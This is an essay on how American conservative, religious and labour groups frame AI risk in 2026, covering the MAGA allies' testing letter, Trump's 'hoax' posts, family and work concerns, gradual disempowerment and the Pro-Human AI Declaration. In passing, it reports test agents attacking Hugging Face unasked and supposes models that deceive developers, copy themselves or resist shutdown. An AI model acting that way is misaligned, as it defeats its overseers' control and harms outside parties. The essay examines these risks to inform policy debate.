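In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him for government testing and approval of potentially dangerous AI systems, which would apply to friendly companies too. Humans First, a conservative group chaired by the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, organised the letter, and Bannon signed it. So did around three dozen church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier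 AI models* also lists Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which had hosted the evangelical ministers' letter a year earlier.

The signatories write that America did not become great by letting "unelected elites" experiment on the public, a phrase quoted in Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). This is the claim about power, but they ask Trump for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment, not for better people to replace the elites. They compare this to the strict control of nuclear materials and the certification of aircraft, as the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* reports. The aircraft comparison suits the loss-of-control argument because an aircraft needs certification however patriotic its manufacturer is.

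The letter is weaker on what the machine might do. The signatories warn that AI can, or soon will, "assist in designing bioweapons, breaking into critical infrastructure, or manipulating financial markets." This describes misuse, because the AI is helping someone. Officials who relied on the letter could test whether a model helps terrorists and never test whether it evades its own developers. The two kinds of test overlap, since a model that can break into a power grid for a criminal could also do it unasked, but officials would also need to look at what a model tends to do with its abilities.

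The signatories asked that models be approved before deployment. Two months later, the attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's own tests, so a rule that applied only when a company wanted to release a model could have come too late to stop it.

Bannon, who had warned of job losses, among other things, over the previous year, said the letter "takes us next level." Axios noted that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from requiring government approval. Fortune (2026) reported that tech billionaires had persuaded Trump to back off an executive order on AI within days of the letter, which is fairly strong evidence for the claim about power. Fortune also reported a Future of Life Institute poll in which 79 per cent of Republican voters supported government testing before release, although the Institute campaigns for such rules and chose the question.

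By October, Humans First had a broader "America First AI Policy" that included export controls and visa restrictions, according to *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026). Export controls could slow foreign rivals, and a government that felt safely ahead might be more willing to let its own companies slow down. But neither export controls nor visa restrictions would make an American model easier to correct. A frame built on nation and elite naturally leads to measures like these, which concern who gets the technology or who enters the country.

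### A fight over authority

Robert Maginnis, the retired army officer who had criticised Thiel for leaving Palantir out of his warnings, read the May letter as part of a larger struggle. In *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (The Washington Stand, 2026), he argues that the fight over AI is "fundamentally a battle over authority". He thinks Americans are right to fear Silicon Valley's new "robber barons", but that giving Washington the power to approve AI systems would make things worse.

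He supports this with recent history, writing that the tax authorities singled out Tea Party groups for scrutiny and that the FBI made serious errors in its applications to monitor an associate of the Trump campaign. He argues that a government that could approve or refuse advanced AI would have enormous influence over speech and the economy, and that the next administration would inherit it. He cites China's surveillance of the Uyghurs as an example of where this leads. He also cites the story of Nebuchadnezzar's golden statue in the Book of Daniel, and says the real issue was the king's demand for allegiance.

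Maginnis avoids the mistake of thinking that patriotic builders would solve the problem. He writes that fallen human nature is at work wherever power concentrates, in legislatures and agencies as well as boardrooms, and that the concentration itself may be the central problem "regardless of which elites hold it". His position is more consistent than Hawley's or Deace's, and it is a useful warning to anyone designing an AI regulator.

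Maginnis's focus on an elite leaves a gap in his proposals, though. He wants transparency, accountability, constitutional restraint, parental authority and local influence. Parents can keep a chatbot out of the house, but they can't test a frontier model for signs that it is deceiving its developers. If neither the companies nor the federal government can be trusted to do that, somebody else has to, and he doesn't name anyone. An independent inspectorate with narrow powers, open records and a right of appeal would answer many of his objections. His commentary doesn't raise the need for one because it treats the machine mainly as something for people to fight over.

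He knows that AI can be dangerous in itself. In another article for The Washington Stand, he warns of autonomous AI gathering authority into "unaccountable systems" and wants the law to reserve certain decisions for humans, including those about nuclear weapons. *The Moment AI Stopped Being a Tool* (2026), which the same outlet had published in April, described how Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of unknown software flaws by itself, one of them 27 years old. A regular reader could have connected these articles, but someone who read only the commentary on the letter would have learned to distrust the regulator without learning what it was supposed to regulate.

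### When the elite gives the warning

Distrust of AI's builders is a problem for AI risk messages because some of the best-known warnings come from those builders. On Monday 14 September 2026, days after Anthropic employees had said publicly that AI might kill everyone, Trump answered them in a burst of posts. He called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", no different from the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He blamed "brilliantly run Destructive Forces" for trying to stop AI. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also described efforts to limit the technology as part of a conspiracy.

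In both Trump's story and Bannon's, a powerful and dishonest group is working against ordinary Americans, and a leader has seen through it. In Bannon's version the group is building something terrible, while in Trump's it is frightening people with a made-up danger. An audience that has learned only to distrust the AI elite has no way to choose between the two stories.

Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, picked out this fair question. Big companies do sometimes ask for rules, usually because they can afford to comply and their smaller rivals can't. The pseudonymous blogger Sundance (2026), in *President Trump Notes AI is Being Politicized*, accused Barack Obama, Musk and Dario Amodei of seeking this kind of "regulatory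 capture". But that explanation doesn't fit Trump's description, because rules that protect a company from competition don't bankrupt it. If the rules would ruin the companies, their leaders are asking for something against their own interests, which is a reason to think they mean what they say.

Sundance also predicted an "October surprise" in which someone who had already built an AI virus would release it at the right moment, so that a frightened public would demand more government. Anyone who believed this would take a real escape by an AI as proof that the plot had begun. Thiel's argument about frightening warnings has a similar effect.

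The economist Daron Acemoglu holds a much more careful version of the same distrust. He told Salon in 2025 that many of the industry's warnings are effectively marketing, because talk of superintelligence helps companies raise money and gain status. Yet he continued to assess the technology itself, and had shortened his own forecast for human-level AI, which he had once expected within about sixty years.

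Two days after Trump's posts, Russell Moore (2026) answered this sort of distrust in the title of *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*. He pointed out that the chief executives of the most influential AI companies agree that their systems are almost beyond human control, and asked why no one cares. He had himself attacked these men as would-be masters of the universe a year and a half earlier, in *Tech Broligarchs Want Jesus Out of the Way* (Moore, 2025).

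Moore's title separates a person's character from whether that person is right, two judgements that the elite frame tends to merge. Awful people sometimes tell the truth, but "might" is the appropriate word because an admission from someone with a product to sell still needs checking. People who distrust the executives can set aside their testimony and read METR's account of the Hugging Face attack instead.

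Populists who blame the builders may even have more reason to worry about the AI itself. If Bannon is right that the builders are irresponsible, their admission that they can't control what they are building is alarming. Populists who combined that admission with the charge of irresponsibility would have a stronger case than with either alone. Bannon has sometimes done this by treating the oligarchs' own predictions as evidence against them.

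### The five questions

In Hawley's speech and Deace's article, powerful people do the harm through AI. Bannon and Allen sometimes treat the machine as a source of harm in its own right, and Hawley and Blumenthal do so plainly in their letter. In Trump's hoax posts, there is no harm from the machine to explain.

These speakers usually warn that wealthy companies will gain control by gathering data, replacing workers and shaping what people see, until nobody can challenge them. This could well happen, even with perfectly obedient AI. But none of the speakers explains how training produces a goal that nobody intended, so their audience has little to answer with when someone says the companies can simply program AI to behave.

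The third question divides the claims most sharply. Well-meaning builders would remove a danger that comes from an anti-human creed, but they may not remove one that comes from concentrated power, because good people can abuse power or pass it on to worse ones. Maginnis recognizes this. Allen's point about "good people" goes further, although his reason concerns the merger of humans and machines as much as any failure of control.

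Hawley fears the end of the American republic and a permanent ruling caste. That would be a catastrophe, but people would survive it and human rulers would still be in charge. When he talks of replacing common people, he means that they would lose their work and standing, though the phrase can sound like extinction. Bannon's claim that nobody can unwind the process is closer to the original AI risk message, because it describes the harm as irreversible.

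The remedies range from lawsuits to a halt. Hawley wants Americans to own their data and to be able to sue companies that take it. He would also repeal Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. The threat of lawsuits would give every company a reason to be careful, whatever its owners believed, but no one could be compensated for extinction. The testing and approval proposed in the May letter would come earlier and apply to the system itself, but they would catch a machine that might escape only if the testers looked for that risk.

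## Is a threat to family and work the same threat?

Hawley and Bannon worry mainly about who controls AI. Other conservatives and the Catholic Church often begin with its effects on family and work: a child confides in a chatbot instead of a parent, a husband prefers a chatbot to his wife, or a father loses the job that supported his family. All of these harms could happen even if AI always followed instructions. They may therefore be a separate problem from loss of control, or an early stage of passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand control to AI.

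### A family that nobody needs

In *A Future for the Family* (2025), Toscano, Morell and colleagues warn that new technology could make the family "functionally and biologically unnecessary." Michael Toscano runs the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank. The statement's signatories include Heritage Foundation president Kevin Roberts, Southern Baptist theologian Albert Mohler and Utah governor Spencer Cox.

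Households once produced much of what they used, taught their own children and nursed their own sick, so their members stayed together partly because they needed one another. Toscano and colleagues think that technology built for armies, bureaucracies and companies has weakened the family, and they want a "re-functionalized household" with real economic work to do. In their view, the danger begins when a technology replaces a human good instead of supplementing it. A chatbot that helps a mother explain fractions to her son, for example, becomes a substitute when he goes to it instead of her.

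They name AI only once, when they list AI sexual companions alongside pornography and sex robots. The Institute for Family Studies has since written much more about chatbots. Its *Don't Let AI Teach Young People About Romance* reports research with the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, which found that one in seven young adults who were seriously dating, engaged or married regularly used romantic AI companions. Its *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports a separate survey in which only 8 per cent of voters agreed that chatbots can be good friends for children.

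The Institute for Family Studies also sees a threat to parental authority. In a brief on the White House's AI Action Plan, it complains that the American government helped create smartphone technology, then left parents to protect their children from it. The Institute urges the Trump administration not to repeat the mistake with AI.

There is little research on children's attachment to chatbots. Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* describes a review of publications from 2020 to 2025, in which only about 5 per cent of the research looked at how AI affects relationships and attachment. The fear that chatbots will weaken children's bonds with their parents is plausible but largely untested. A few terrible cases, including teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, show that the harm can be severe, but they can't be used to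 estimate how common it is.

### Work as a vocation

Toscano and colleagues defend work largely because it supports marriage. They want technology that makes workers more skilled instead of replacing them. Where automation does the most harm, they would invest in new jobs and training, especially in industries that raise marriage rates.

Catholic teaching also treats work as good for the worker. In the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891), Pope Leo XIII defended labourers during the Industrial Revolution and insisted on a wage they could live on. John Paul II added in *Laborem Exercens* (1981) that people become more fully human by working, and that work exists to serve the person. On this view, a monthly payment from the government could replace a lost wage but not the good that people get from working.

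Pope Leo XIV chose his name partly because of Leo XIII. Soon after his election in May 2025, he spoke of defending "human dignity, justice and labor" in a new industrial revolution, as Perrigo reports. His encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is dated 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*.

The Pope has since spoken again about both family and work. In August 2026 he told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination and that AI threatened the family, according to Gioino's *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (2026). He asked them to set up oversight so that AI would serve the common good, as Arocho Esteves reports in *Pope urges lawmakers to protect families as AI reshapes daily life* (2026). In Argentina that November, he urged governments to prioritize access to work and to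 judge economic progress by it, according to Open Magazine's *Unregulated AI Puts Jobs and Workers' Dignity at Risk* (2026).

An obedient AI could do everything the Pope warned about in August and November. But he also takes the larger fear seriously. The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026) reports that on a flight from Metz to Rome in September, he told journalists he could still "sleep at night" and cautioned them against dismissing warnings about the risks to humanity. He seems to hold both concerns and treat them as separate.

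### The case for treating them separately

Perhaps AI companions are a problem of product design, layoffs a problem of economics, and loss of control a problem of engineering. If so, a law could solve one of them completely and do nothing about the others, and the GUARD Act comes close to doing that. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and make all chatbots disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves. Civil liberties groups call the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar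 minors from interacting with AI*.

Even if the bill had become law and worked perfectly, so that no child in America had an AI companion, OpenAI could still have run its hacking test in July 2026, because the test involved no children. The agents would have had the same reason to attack Hugging Face.

The two problems overlap slightly. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide is misaligned, because its makers never wanted it to do that, and the threat of prosecution gives them a reason to fix it. But a company could also comply with the law by checking ages and shutting children out, without changing the model.

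A rule requiring companies to report layoffs caused by AI would do even less. The government would learn how many jobs had been lost, but the rule wouldn't save any of them or help anyone switch off a rogue system. A politician could still vote for both measures and tell constituents that Congress had dealt with AI.

That is a good reason not to treat the family and work frames as a complete version of the original argument, but it covers only active loss of control.

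### How people could lose control without a revolt

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their own civilisation while every AI did roughly what its users asked. Their argument, which appeared a month before the family statement, has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees that they will. A shopper can reliably buy coffee because thousands of strangers, mostly acting out of self-interest, grow it, ship it and brew it.
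2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because the systems can't run without human work and thought. In the United States about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Businesses serve people who have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work.
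3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers.
4. Some existing incentives are already bad for people, and AI may follow them more effectively. Companies that profit from compulsive use of an app, for example, could use AI to find and exploit psychological weaknesses faster.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on changing public opinion.
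6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence what happens. They might not even be able to afford land, energy or food, and humanity could die out.

The second step is easy to miss because people have never lived without that kind of influence. Kulveit and colleagues use government to show how much depends on it. Even a dictator needs soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated security forces wouldn't have that problem. If it also relied on taxes from AI companies, it would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

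Welfare payments wouldn't necessarily solve this. If the state supported everyone whom AI had put out of work, they would become more dependent on a state that needed them less. Unlike workers, they would have no labor to withhold, which gives the Catholic insistence on work a political meaning as well as a spiritual one.

All of this could happen without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to a faster rival that doesn't, so a kind and careful employer would face the same pressure as a greedy one. A country that refuses to automate may also fall behind its neighbours.

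### What the family argument has in common with this

Toscano and colleagues argue that a household looks after its members better when it needs them, which is roughly what Kulveit and colleagues argue about the state. Conservatives who believe that families weakened as they lost their practical functions therefore already accept an important part of the gradual disempowerment argument, and only have to extend it from families to governments and economies. This shared reasoning is a firmer basis for agreement than a shared dislike of Silicon Valley.

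AI companions also appear in both accounts. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a machine can easily supply limitless patience and affection, which most people can't get from other humans. They add that cultures have always depended on living people, so a belief that badly harmed the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, for example, forbade sex and have almost died out. If AI systems could spread a belief by themselves, it might survive however much it harmed humans.

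The two groups disagree about what counts as harm. Kulveit and colleagues judge a system by how well it gives people what they want, and they write that a world full of AI companions is "not obviously bad in and of itself". They object that people in such a world would have less power to steer their culture. Toscano and colleagues would say that a husband who gets exactly what he wants from a chatbot has already lost something, and so has his wife. If they are right, the family frame accounts for harm that the researchers' standard leaves out.

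*God, Humanity and AI* (Jones, 2025) connects the two threats for religious readers. The article first appeared on the website of *Liberty*, a religious freedom magazine, and a Seventh-day Adventist news site republished it. Jones describes chatbot companions, displaced workers and a "culture of substitution", giving the example of a church in Lucerne whose chatbot answered questions as if it were Jesus. He concludes that companies' pursuit of AI that replaces people, and the "inevitable ceding of control", will disempower humanity.

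Jones also includes the active kind of loss of control. He writes that superhuman autonomous systems would be uncontrollable by nature, without explaining why. He also imagines powerful AI "either controlled by an atheistic elite or spinning out of control." Here he separates concentration of power from loss of control, which Hawley did not do in his conference speech.

The word "inevitable" is too strong, though. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, and so does Jones, who calls for licensing, safety standards and liability. When he describes the gradual loss of control, he cites an article from the Future of Life Institute, which had also hosted the evangelical ministers' letter. So he got the idea at least partly from AI safety campaigners, but it fit easily into his religious argument about what machines should not replace.

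### Does it hold up?

Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by AI to today's "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil money and need little tax from their citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, draws the same comparison but exaggerates it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Most Saudis don't, and many live comfortably but have very little say in how their country is run. Saudi Arabia therefore better illustrates the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people stay well off but lose influence.

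Norway is a harder case for this argument because it has both a lot of oil and a healthy democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still depends on its people's work and taxes. Its example suggests that good institutions can withstand some of the pressure, but it can't show whether they would survive if almost nobody's work were needed.

A second objection is that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes. If progress stalled while employers still needed most workers, those workers would keep much of their bargaining power.

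One person's reliance on a chatbot is also very different from all of humanity losing power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for disempowerment in real conversations with AI, treats the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear as more permanent and pervasive than anything that happens to a single user. But it suggests how one could lead to the other. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the humans in those teams let the AI's values shape their work, and the teams win because they are faster, important work could drift away from human values while people still do some of it.

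Job losses also connect more directly to the original argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people may keep the technical ability to switch a system off but not use it because doing so would cause too much damage. A hospital might let AI run its pharmacy, rosters and records for ten years, and lay off the staff who knew how to work without it. If the AI began to behave strangely, the managers could still switch it off, but patients might die. A misaligned system wouldn't need to resist shutdown if that risk kept the managers from switching it off.

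The harms to family and work are part of the original concern, because mass replacement of workers is central to gradual disempowerment and could also make a runaway system harder to stop. But the original concern also includes misaligned AI breaking free, which Kulveit and colleagues distinguish from their own scenario. A lab could build a superintelligence that escaped next year, while nearly everyone still had a job and a family.

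### A law that would address both

Ohio legislators have considered a bill that addresses concerns about both family and work, at least in part. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, sponsored by Representative Thad Claggett, would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. No AI could be a person's spouse or a company's officer, director or manager, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. A similar Missouri bill would also prevent AI from owning property, including financial accounts, according to a Missouri House of Representatives summary.

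If a company found that an AI made better decisions than its managers and wanted to put it in charge, the Missouri bill would void the appointment. A human would have to keep the job and answer for the results. The AI also couldn't build up wealth of its own, which is close to one of the measures Kulveit and colleagues suggest. The bill would rule out marriage to a machine too, which is a family concern. AI safety campaigners also supported the Ohio bill. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI among the witnesses in favour.

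Both bills are weak because they regulate titles more than behaviour. A human manager could approve everything the AI recommended without reading it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use such workarounds whatever the law intends, and they regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. A ban on marrying AI would also do little about AI companions, since few of their users are likely to be planning to marry one.

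Neither ban would stop an agent from breaking into another company's computers, because it could do that without a job title or a bank account. Another provision of the Ohio bill might help. According to Meeker's *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, it would require developers, manufacturers and owners to prioritise safety mechanisms that prevent direct harm to people or property. How much this helped would depend on whether those mechanisms worked on a system trying to get around them.

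A different law could link protecting work more closely to keeping control of AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent backup systems, people who keep their expertise, and tested procedures for handing work back to them. A legislature could require hospitals, banks and power companies to employ enough trained people to run essential services without AI, and to practise this. That would protect some of the skilled work that the Pope and Toscano both value, and it would make an emergency shutdown a realistic choice. It would be expensive, and it wouldn't stop a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

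### The five questions

In the family and work frames, companies usually do the harm by selling substitutes for parents, spouses and workers. Kulveit and colleagues mostly blame competition, which pushes companies and governments to rely on AI whether or not anyone wants the result. Neither account depends on a machine with its own goals, although Jones adds one.

In this argument, AI first replaces people, and people then come to depend on it. Nothing has to go wrong in training, so someone who knew only this argument might assume that an AI that followed instructions would be safe. Kulveit and colleagues warn people who hold the original view against a similar mistake, because even perfectly aligning each system wouldn't keep humans in charge.

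Whether better builders would remove the threat depends on the harm. A decent company could refuse to sell AI companions to children, so better builders would remove much of that problem, but they wouldn't remove the pressure to automate. In the original argument, well-meaning people fail to build what they intended, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that they can lose control even if they build exactly what they intended.

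Losing a child or a livelihood is a catastrophe for a family, and Catholics would add that losing work can harm a person's dignity even when the bills are paid. But humanity could recover from these harms. Gradual disempowerment would be permanent and could end in extinction, and a parent who had heard only about AI companions would have no reason to suspect that.

The family and work frames lead to age limits, liability, job training and protection for workers. Gradual disempowerment calls for limits on AI's authority and for international coordination. Many people worried about loss of control want a slowdown, and these measures fit better with that. The family statement's support for open-source software could work against a slowdown. Toscano and colleagues favour such software because it makes households less dependent on "distant power centers". If legislators applied that principle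 to the most powerful AI models, anyone could keep a copy of a model, so it could not be recalled if it turned out to be dangerous.

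## What does "pro-human" mean to those who use it?

In March 2026 Michael Toscano's Institute for Family Studies joined trade unions, religious groups and AI researchers in backing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The declaration sets out principles on children, jobs, monopolies and the control of superintelligence, all under the label "pro-human". Because the label specifies who needs protection but not from what, people who fear quite different things can use it and appear to agree.

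### How the Declaration came about

*Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a meeting of about 90 people in a New Orleans hotel that January. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute had invited them, and nobody knew who else was coming until they walked in. Church leaders and conservative academics sat beside union representatives.

The Institute deliberately invited no one from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, had noticed that companies' size and money let their interests dominate such meetings. In 2017 the Institute had taken the opposite approach. It drew up 23 principles for AI at a conference in Asilomar, California, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed them. Anthony Aguirre, now the Institute's chief executive, told Nguyen that former colleagues had since come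 to head companies racing one another to AGI.

*“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the participants wrote the text at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. At least 94 per cent of the people there approved each position. But the Institute wrote the preamble by itself, and the signatories agree only "with the spirit of" the principles, so a signature is weak evidence that someone supports any particular principle.

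The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* later listed 908 people and 313 organizations as signatories. They include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Steve Bannon, and Johnnie Moore, who had helped write a letter to President Trump the year before. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, also signed, although the organizers had kept the industry out of the drafting. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that the Institute used the label again for a "Pro-Human Assembly" in September, where Bannon and Bernie Sanders both spoke.

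### What the signatories ask for

The Declaration contains 33 principles under five headings. The headings overlap somewhat in the kinds of danger they cover, so this table sorts the principles by the danger each mainly addresses. Some placements are debatable. "Shared prosperity", for example, is about lost wages as well as concentrated wealth.

| Main concern | Principles |
|---|---|
| Active loss of control | Human control is non-negotiable; meaningful human control; no superintelligence race; off-switch; no reckless architectures; independent oversight |
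| Passive loss of control | Avoid societal lock-in; no AI personhood; avoiding enfeeblement |
| Concentrated power | No AI monopolies; shared prosperity; no corporate welfare; democratic authority over major transitions; liberty; no regulatory capture |
| Everyday harms | Defense of family and community bonds; child protection; right to grow; pre-deployment testing of chatbots; bot-or-not labeling; no deceptive identity; no behavioral addiction; data rights and privacy; psychological privacy; AI loyalty |
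| More than one of these | Capability honesty; genuine value creation; trustworthiness; no liability shield; developer liability; personal liability; independent safety standards; failure transparency |

The principles on active loss of control come first and are among the strictest. The signatories would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. They want operators to be able to shut powerful systems down promptly. They also want independent reviewers to examine any highly autonomous system before anyone develops it, if it isn't obvious that people could control it. Bannon and other Trump allies asked for less in their letter that May, which called for approval only before deployment.

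In one of these principles, the signatories write that AI systems "must not be designed" so that they can copy themselves, improve themselves or resist shutdown. But training can produce behaviour that no designer wanted, so a developer could follow this wording and still end up with a model that resisted shutdown.

The preamble is much further from the original argument. The Future of Life Institute exists largely because its founders feared that AI could end humanity, yet the preamble doesn't mention extinction. It warns of a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs and decisions, "concentrating ever more power in unaccountable institutions and their machines." It adds that an "influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity. That comes closest to extinction, but it is a warning about what some people want, whereas the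 loss-of-control argument is about what a machine might do without anyone wanting it to.

The Institute's leaders spoke in much the same way when they released the text. Tegmark told reporters that companies want to build superintelligence, "which, by definition, can replace every human job," according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Aguirre talked about harm to children, lost jobs, and a few billionaires holding power. Both know the argument about control well. Tegmark had explained it to a Vatican audience, and Aguirre has written a study arguing that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than give it to their owners. They presumably chose the themes this coalition could most easily share.

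### What counts as anti-human?

Tegmark sees the threat as a machine that can take people's places. Joe Allen, who used to cover transhumanism for Bannon's *War Room*, is similarly suspicious of the machine itself. The website Attack of the Fanboy reports that he said everyone deserves a say in technology that could be "fundamentally anti-human". Of the common meanings, this one is closest to the original argument because it doesn't depend on who builds the machine. The two still differ, since a machine can replace people at work while obeying every instruction.

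Other speakers use "pro-human" to oppose the people building AI. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Must Serve Human Flourishing* asserts that Google's co-founder Larry Page is content for AI to replace the human race, and that he calls people who object "speciesist". It also recalls that when an interviewer asked Peter Thiel whether humanity should survive, he paused before giving a reluctant "yes, but...". The think tank concludes that transhumanists dominate the industry and want to make mankind obsolete. Page's reported opinion and Thiel's hesitation are weak evidence of what a whole industry wants, and Thiel did say yes. But some people do call themselves "AI successionists" and argue openly that machines might be better than humans at carrying value into the future.

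Trade unionists are more likely to use "pro-human" to mean opposing an economy that has no use for workers. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American federation of unions, added its own statement to the Declaration. It calls work "an essential element of human dignity" and asks for stronger bargaining rights, better training and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. It affirms the need to keep humans in charge, but none of its eight policy requests concerns shutdown or superintelligence. Alan Minsky, who heads the Progressive Democrats of America, complained to Nguyen about the unfair distribution of wealth and about executives' contempt for "the average person's welfare". He also said that executives no longer even react to an existential threat. Senator Josh Hawley, on the right, similarly says that transhumanism denies the common man's worth.

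For many Christians, people have worth because God made them in his image, so a culture can be anti-human even if everyone in it has a job. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports Allen's view that transhumanism should trouble Christians because it claims that human invention can supersede God's creation. Robert Maginnis, writing in The Washington Stand that "computation is not conscience", fears that people will confuse processing information with wisdom and surrender their judgement to machines. His worry is partly about passive loss of control, but he would presumably object even if the machines always judged well.

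Toscano combined several of these meanings when he endorsed the Declaration. He accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". A listener could take this as an attack on AI developers' beliefs, on chatbots that replace parents, or on a government that allows all of this.

"Pro-human" language can also promote business. *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy* (Blaszczyk, 2025) warned that companies and politicians can easily adopt humanist language for their own purposes. Governor Spencer Cox, who had signed Toscano's family statement, launched Utah's Pro-Human AI Initiative. The state's description of it, *About the Initiative*, promotes Utah's billion-dollar start-ups and promises "regulatory relief that supports innovation", along with safeguards such as labels for bots. It also promises to prevent a "loss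 of agency and control", but its example is social media. Cox may be sincere, though he and Bengio use the same word for very different programmes.

### Humans First

By May 2025, Allen was describing his view of AI as "Humans First." According to Transformer, he has never been convinced that AI will lead to collective ruin. He thought the warnings of people he calls "doomers" were exaggerated but compelling enough to start a social movement. That summer he began discussing one with leaders of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Two of the Center's staff incorporated the group in January 2026, and the Center lent it money to get started.

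Humans First launched in March with a left-wing and a right-wing branch. In its invitation to a town hall in a New York church, the group promised that ordinary Americans would control AI "instead of Big AI." Control here means ownership and political influence. The promise depends on somebody being able to control AI, and the original argument about AI risk is that this may not be possible.

Spitfire News, an independent newsletter, sent a reporter to that meeting. The organizers suggested that AI could become more intelligent than people and kill everyone. One man had come because he had read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes that case. But a student talked about entry-level jobs and children's learning, and a therapist was worried about patients who took their problems to flattering chatbots. When the organizers asked who was concerned about mass surveillance, nearly every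 hand went up. They also invited people to write down their worries for delivery to politicians in Washington, so the politicians would have received the audience's concerns as well as the organizers'.

A month later the group relaunched under the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer as an organization of conservatives who wanted an "America First AI policy". In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said that the left and right talk and work too differently to share an organization. She got involved because of stories about chatbots that manipulated children or helped adults commit crimes or kill themselves, and she described her agenda as "family-first". Allen, who had wanted to reach both sides, left the group.

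Some Trump supporters suspect that Humans First is a front for effective altruists, because a foundation rooted in that movement had given the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million by early 2024. Kremer replies that her group has taken no money from the foundation's main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, and that she hadn't heard of effective altruism until recently. By August the group still hadn't repaid its loan from the Center, according to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from the same foundation. The group's origin probably helps explain why it talks so much about families but also wants the government to test and approve the most powerful models, though it doesn't make its supporters' concerns any less real.

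The label has since broadened further. In July, Humans First held a national day of protest against data centres. A reporter from Transformer joined more than 30 people marching in New Jersey and found that most of those interviewed knew little about the group beyond its name. Blocking enough data centres could slow AI down, whatever the protesters' reasons. But one local organizer suggested that the "high elites" should build their data centres on Jeffrey Epstein's island, and moving a data centre wouldn't make the models inside it any easier to correct.

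### The case for a shared label

Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that her union could have campaigned for child safety on its own, but that lawmakers become nervous when unions, churches and people from the other party demand something together. Javorsky kept hearing people in New Orleans say that they wouldn't have "the luxury of debating all of those other issues" unless they got this one right. They had a point, because opponents and supporters of abortion rights both need a society in which people still make the decisions.

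A better argument than numbers is that many of these harms come from the decision to build general systems that work without supervision. A system that can do an employee's whole job can probably also find ways around its owner's instructions, so a company that built more limited tools would reduce both dangers. This is roughly what the Future of Life Institute means by a "race to replace", and it doesn't distort the original argument. It doesn't cover everything in the Declaration, though, because a chatbot can exploit a lonely child without being able to do anyone's job.

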